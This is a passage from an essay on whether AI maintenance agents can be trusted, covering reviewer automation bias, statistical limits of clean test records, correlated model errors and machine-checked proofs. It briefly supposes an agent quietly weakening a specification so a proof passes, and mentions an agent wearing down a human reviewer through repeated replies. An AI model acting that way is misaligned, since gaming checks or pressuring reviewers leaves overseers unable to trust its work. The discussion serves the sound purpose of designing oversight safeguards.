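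In its own account of the experiment, Anthropic reports that engineers with AI averaged 50 per cent on a quiz straight after the task, compared with 67 per cent for those without. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

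| Use of the AI assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Left all the code to it | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then left the code to it | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
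| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better scores may be partly due to those engineers being more curious or more able. The seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as people without AI, and took only a few minutes longer than those who handed over everything, which was the fastest approach. A maintainer as short of review time as Déramond would still have good reason to hand over everything.

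In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions whether the paper proves, as people have claimed, that AI makes them slower and dumber. A short task and an immediate quiz cannot show what happens over a career. But the results suggest that someone who has just had AI write unfamiliar code may not be ready to check it.

### Reviewers who accept wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in the summer of 2025 that tested whether doctors in Pakistan would catch an AI's mistakes. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in its suggestions on three of the cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, and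 that those given the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower. A newsletter by Patel gives the average scores as 73.3 per cent with the planted errors and 84.9 per cent without.

The course did not prevent the mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that every doctor had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done even worse without it. The review also describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right, but 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

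People can also take the lack of a warning from an AI as a sign that nothing is wrong. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers looked at cancers that an AI system had failed to mark. They typically caught 71 per cent of them when working alone but only 39 per cent when working with the AI. An alarm filter that drops an important alarm could likewise make operators less likely to spot the problem in readings they can still see.

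These experiments probably overstate the everyday danger. The radiologists received wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases, far more than a system in clinical use would give, and no patient's health was at stake. The weakness also isn't unique to AI. Sánchez cites a study in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

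Easy access to AI answers may also make people less likely to admit what they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people with access to AI advice almost stopped saying that they did not know, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy partly reversed this. A reviewer who repeats the AI's answer instead of admitting that they don't understand a change gives colleagues no reason to look again.

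### How far the results carry

The study of pilots is the closest match to a grid control room, where people also supervise reliable automation and sometimes have to diagnose a fault quickly. The colonoscopy studies match less closely because those doctors found something in about a quarter of procedures, which kept them in practice, whereas a grid operator may wait years for a serious emergency.

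None of these experiments tested professionals who review agents' code every day, but there are reasons to expect similar trouble. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that a reviewer can often catch a colleague's mistake because the two think differently, while a language model's code looks plausible even when it is faulty. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), programmers also say that polished AI code is harder to review. One felt more drained after reading it for a few hours than after writing code for twice as long.

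*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 professional analysts checking data analyses made by AI. They first looked at what the tool had done, and didn't ask whether the results made sense until something looked wrong. A plausible mistake might never prompt that second check. But code reviewers have advantages the radiologists lacked. They can run the program, ask another tool to test it, postpone a doubtful change, and often undo a change that causes trouble.

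### Skills that nobody may need back

Some lost skills do not matter much. None of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study still practised navigating by radio beacons alone, but that is a small loss if modern equipment almost never fails. Anthropic likewise expects that programmers will have less need to remember exact syntax.

AI can also more than make up for a decline in human skill. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, breast screening with AI support caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. In software, AI has found hundreds of flaws in Firefox that people had missed. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre described one response to the Polish study as "who cares if more cancer is identified", but added that an unsupervised AI could make mistakes on a massive scale.

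The Polish figures are less reassuring than that response suggests. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of procedures with AI. That was better than their 22.4 per cent without it in the same months, but no better than the 28.4 per cent they had achieved before AI was introduced.

Whether a skill is worth keeping depends on who or what would do the job if the AI failed. Few operators need to calculate power flows by hand if a separate program can do it. But a person who is supposed to judge the AI's diagnosis has to be able to diagnose faults. Even that ability may not be enough when the machine is much better at the task. Bainbridge thought people could then judge only whether its decisions seemed broadly acceptable, and she called detailed checking impossible.

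### What drills can do

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift or, if that wasn't possible, practise on a simulator. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general ways of working through a problem. She also saw that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice on the job.

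The evidence for drills is mixed. Casner and colleagues cite a study in the British Journal of Anaesthesia in which people kept a complex procedural skill for at least a year after a single session on a realistic simulator. They also think computer-based simulators could help pilots maintain their navigation and diagnostic skills. But in their own experiment, the seven pilots who at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings at their airlines did no better on the three faults than the other nine.

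One possible reason is that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) found that pilots responded well to emergencies such as a stall when they were presented as in training, but less well and less consistently when they came as a surprise. Drills for grid operators, who already train on simulators, should therefore vary the fault and its timing.

If AI did cause the fall in detection in the Polish study, working without AI on about half of all procedures was not enough to prevent it. Practice may do little good if people don't give it their full attention.

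Software projects could test reviewers' attention by planting a known fault in a copy of a change, as airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers afterwards which faults were planted would reduce the loss of trust.

People can also practise during ordinary work by forming a view before they see the AI's answer. In experiments summarised in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, making people engage with a task first reduced their over-reliance on AI, though it took more effort. Explanations from the AI could make people rely on it more, whether or not it was right. A maintainer could write down what she thinks is causing a bug before opening the agent's fix. She would not have time to do this for every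 change, but doing it for a random one in ten would keep her in practice and show her whether her diagnoses were getting worse.

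## Test records and machine-checked proofs as grounds for trust

Reviewers' lack of time or practice would matter less if the work came with its own evidence, such as a long record of changes that caused no trouble, or a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program cannot fail in a particular way. AI agents can produce both much faster than people can, and neither requires a maintainer with a career or reputation to lose.

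### How much a clean record shows

An agent that sometimes fails can still get through a long run of changes by luck. If each change fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n changes all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To put an upper limit on p, statisticians usually find the failure rate at which n successes in a row would occur only 5 per cent of the time. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is known as the rule of three.

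| Changes without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million changes | Time needed at 50 changes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 6 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 2 months |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 16 years |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 164 years |

An agent that has made 3,000 changes without a failure might still fail once in every 1,000. Its true failure rate may be far lower, but the record alone cannot show that. One failure among the 3,000 would raise the upper bound on the rate only from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent, so a perfect record is not much better evidence than one with a single failure.

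Many copies of an agent can build up a record faster than any person. Ten thousand copies making 50 changes a day each would reach three million in six days. But the rule of three assumes independent trials, and changes made by copies of one model are not independent. If all the copies mishandle dates on 29 February, three million clean changes made in June are no evidence about that fault. The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. Jia Tan's backdoored releases of xz would have counted as clean until Andres Freund investigated the slow logins.

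### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Some systems need failure rates far below anything in the table. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the common requirement that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has several critical systems.

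They asked what someone with no other information should conclude after watching a program run without failing. Under their assumptions, the program has an even chance of running at least as long again before its first failure. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, an observer would have to watch a billion hours of flawless operation, or about 114,000 years. Even with a thousand computers running at once, the test would take 114 years. In another of their examples, testers who have time for only 1,000 hours of testing can conclude that the program has even odds of running a million hours without failure only if they more or less believed it before they started.

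Fixing faults as they appear makes software more reliable, but with diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find and remove the common faults early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so after each repair testers need another long run without failure before they can be confident in it. This is a problem for maintenance, which consists largely of making changes.

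A good development method provides only limited evidence that a new system will be reliable. If a method has produced ten very reliable systems out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the eleventh will be as good is about 11 in 12. That is encouraging, but too low for a system that people's lives depend on, such as one in an aircraft.

Littlewood and Strigini argued that people can know software is extremely reliable only after many copies have run for a long time. They did not deny that such software exists. Bell's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage on 15 January 1990. Because such reliability is hard to confirm, Britain's nuclear regulator did not let anyone assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needing more safety had to get it from separate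 equipment. Most software maintenance is less demanding, because operators can often undo a bad change within minutes. A bound of 0.1 per cent may be good enough for a website's layout tools, but not for a program that disconnects power lines.

### New versions and new kinds of task

A record is evidence about future work only if the future work resembles the past. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software engineers have no accepted way to measure the similarity of two programs or two tasks. An agent's record therefore needs to be broken down by type of task, which makes it look much weaker. Suppose that 2,940 of an agent's 3,000 clean changes corrected documentation and 60 altered databases. The upper bound on the failure rate is still about 0.1 per cent for documentation, but it is 3/60, or 5 per cent, for databases. By the same rule, the 68 trouble-free installations of the FAA's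 router before November's ground stop would allow a failure rate of up to 4.4 per cent, even if every site had been alike.

New model versions cause a similar problem. If an agent makes 1,000 changes a month and its operator installs a new version every three months, each version reaches 3,000 changes just as it is replaced. Applying the old version's record to the new one assumes that the new one is at least as reliable, which is what the operator needs to find out. The operator can give the new version all 3,000 old tasks before letting it touch a live system, which nobody can do with a human successor. This test would have the same weaknesses as a licensing examination for an agent.

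### Ten reviewers with the same blind spot

Having several agents check each change helps less when the agents tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of ten reviewers misses a certain kind of fault one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss it with probability 0.1¹⁰, or once in ten billion cases. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they will all miss it together once in ten cases, so the ten will catch no more of these faults than one reviewer would.

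Reviewers' mistakes can coincide even when the reviewers are not copies of one another, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose one fault in ten is subtle, and each reviewer misses subtle faults 91 per cent of the time and the other faults only 1 per cent of the time. Each reviewer still misses one fault in ten on average, and the reviewers never influence each other. But all ten reviewers now miss about one fault in 26, nearly always a subtle one.

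In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether people who write the same program separately make independent mistakes. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program decided, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of the inputs. But more than one version failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent mistakes would have produced, and eight versions failed together on two of them.

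Having several versions can still be worthwhile. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence that it brings some gain in reliability over a single version. But multiplying the versions' failure rates together is a mistake, because it assumes that they fail independently.

Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. The larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*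 (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, so the figures for code review today may well differ. An operator could check by planting faults in old changes and counting how often two reviewing models miss the same ones.

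Using a second model from another company is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears, though better than using a second copy of the first. A check that works in a different way should help more. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents translated the program that runs most Python code, function by function, into a language for mathematical proofs. A second agent has to accept each translation, but it might misread the original just as the first did. Each translation also has to behave like the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, which would often expose a misreading shared by both agents. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could let ordinary Python code crash the program or corrupt its memory.

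### Letting a computer check the argument

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program meets a written specification. An agent might write such a proof in Lean or Rocq, two languages made for the purpose. A small program called a checker then goes through every step. If any step does not follow, the checker rejects the proof and the agent tries again.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that proof checking suits language models well because the checker will reject any nonsense a model invents along the way. He would rather have AI-written code with a proof than code written by hand. His argument is good for the property that was proved. A human reviewer may be swayed by a confident explanation or give in after the twentieth reply, as apparently happened with Fedora's installer, but a checker runs the same test however often the agent tries. The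 result also doesn't depend on whether the agent has an honest operator, a long record or a new model version.

Until recently, very few software projects could put in the work that a machine-checked proof requires. The best-known example of a program verified this way is the seL4 kernel, the central part of an operating system that controls access to memory and devices. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. At that rate, a library of 50,000 lines would take one person about 115 years.

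### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026 Anthropic and a company called Theorem reported that AI had changed this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. All were already in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes, a method called fuzzing. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes its input to part of a library.

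The project automatically turned these tests into specifications. A fuzz test can show that the inputs tried caused no crash, whereas the proof has to show that no input within a set size limit can cause one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs and inputs under 64 MB. They address whether each program exits normally, without a crash, a failed internal check or a memory error, such as writing past the end of the space set aside for some data. Attackers often use memory errors to take over a computer. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all.

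In some cases, Claude had to fix crash-causing bugs in a library before it could prove that the code never crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on a Russian open-source news site, reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a memory error in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files. The proof for a patched library applies to the repaired code, so anyone still running an older release does not benefit from it.

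The proofs are about the compiled program, the instructions that a chip runs, so there is no need to trust the compiler that produced them. OpenNET puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, with a typical program of 18,000 instructions needing about 600,000 lines. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, writes of a billion lines. Either total is too long for anyone to read, but a sound checker makes reading the proofs unnecessary.

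Proofs now take much less work than the 20 person-years spent on seL4, but most of the new ones also prove less. The seL4 proof showed that the kernel does what its specification requires, while most of the new proofs show only that a program does not crash. A decompression library that always returned an empty file could pass, unless the test program checked the output. Claude went further in one case and proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

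*The Prover Is the Judge* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a paper by Tobias Philipp in which a coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software under supervision. An automatic prover confirmed 49,280 conditions about the code. Supervising the agent took an estimated twentieth to fortieth of the labour that verification by hand would have taken, but the proofs missed several critical defects.

### What a proof leaves open

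A proof can be valid even when the specification leaves out something users need. Suppose a specification for sorting a list requires only that the result be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it, because the specification doesn't also require the result to contain the same items as the original. That omission is easy to spot, but a similar one in the rules for who may open a hospital record would be much harder to find. A maintenance agent that misunderstands what users need may also make the same mistake in both the program and the specification, and the proof will then pass the checker.

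In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to greatly reduce errors in proofs, which has happened, but they thought the gap between a formal description and the real world would remain. They thought proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems existed yet. Protecting a library from memory errors may now be one, within stated limits.

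Those limits leave plenty of room for bugs. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports a test in which 105 million runs of a program verified in Lean turned up no memory errors in its own code, but did turn up two bugs outside the proofs. One was in a part with no specification, and the other was in the supporting software every Lean program relies on. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* describes the same pattern over a decade of work on cryptographic libraries. Large verified parts stayed free of bugs, while bugs repeatedly appeared in the unverified code that connected them to other software. Developers and users often found these bugs through ordinary review and testing. This is good evidence that proofs work where they apply, though Cryspen develops verified software and has an interest in saying so.

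OpenNET lists several things the proofs for the 123 libraries don't cover, including programs that do several tasks at once, code that a program loads while it runs, and chip faults. The proofs also assume a RISC-V chip, whereas most phones and laptops use other designs. A memory error in the source code would usually appear on any chip, so the proofs are still reassuring for those devices, even though they don't formally apply to them.

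Researchers can reduce some of these limits by modeling more of the machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*) are using AI agents to verify a small operating system against a model that includes interruptions, devices that write to memory, and power failures. The model still describes how the chip should behave, and an overheated or badly made chip may behave differently.

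The checker could also contain a mistake, but Kleppmann considers this a small risk because a checker is short and can itself be verified. A more practical worry is that an agent might quietly weaken the specification until a proof succeeds. As a safeguard, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) accepted a proof only if the checker had compared it with a previously approved specification. Operators of maintenance agents should do the same and keep the approved copy where the agent cannot edit it.

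### Who reads the specifications

Chaudhuri and colleagues used their agents to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal, such as that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which describe the security properties and how the chip works. People have 250 times less to read, but 26,000 lines would still fill a book of about 500 pages, in a language that few programmers know. An agent wrote the specifications with human guidance.

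Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* gives a smaller example. Checking the formal statements for a complete cryptographic protocol can mean reading a thousand lines of Lean, which the company found much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand. To speed this up, Claude prepared a document that set each formal statement beside its English version. This is a sensible aid, but if the same model writes the formal statement and then explains it in English, it may get both wrong in the same way, so the English should come from the people who know what the protocol is for.

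People also need to be able to name the part that was verified. In October 2025, Succinct announced a project to verify the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. In May 2026, Gunton had to explain in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* how a system with verified parts could contain a bug, since the verification had established strong properties for only certain parts. Keles, who is optimistic about formal verification, complains that people mean many different things when they call software "verified". A useful label would state the property proved, the release covered, the limits on inputs and who approved the specification.

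Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that, as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model it. Their company sells help with those decisions, but the projects above support their claim. The 123 libraries were a good place to start partly because nobody had to debate the specification. Everyone wants a library not to crash, and the fuzz tests already existed. People may disagree about what a payroll program or a hospital's access rules should do, and few of the people who know the rules can read Lean.

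Most users will therefore still defer to someone, as they do with bridges. In Hardwig's terms, the chain of trust now has to end with a person who understood the specification, rather than one who understood all the code. This helps with maintenance because one careful reading can cover many changes. If an agent rewrites a library to make it faster, it can supply a new proof against the same specification, and users need not care which model version did the work. Adding a feature, though, usually means changing the specification, and someone then has to read it again.

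### Grids and networks

Software is easier to prove things about than most infrastructure because chips are designed to follow exact rules. A proof about a power grid would need a model of lines, weather, generators and customers, all of which change even when nobody edits the code. In 2003, a proof that FirstEnergy's control software never overloaded a line would not have kept the company's lines clear of trees, and a proof that MISO's program calculated correctly would not have given MISO the missing information that a line was out of service. Even equipment that meets its specification can do harm, as the relay on the Sammis-Star line did when it responded to an overload as if it were a short circuit.

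Computer networks fall in between. Engineers can describe a router's rules exactly, and could prove, for example, that no change by an agent will cut off both the main and the backup route. But the proof would have to assume that the fibre works, and at El Dorado the fibre failed.

Builders add a margin to allow for uncertainty in their models, as Kansas City's code did for walkway connections. Littlewood and Strigini observed that software has no clear equivalent, because it fails on particular combinations of events and not simply when the load gets too high. But a power grid does have margins, and a small verified program could protect them by rejecting any switching command from an AI agent that would leave the grid unable to survive the loss of one more line. The program's model of the grid might be out of date, so it should also compare its predicted flows with readings from the lines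 and hand control back to the operators when the two disagree.
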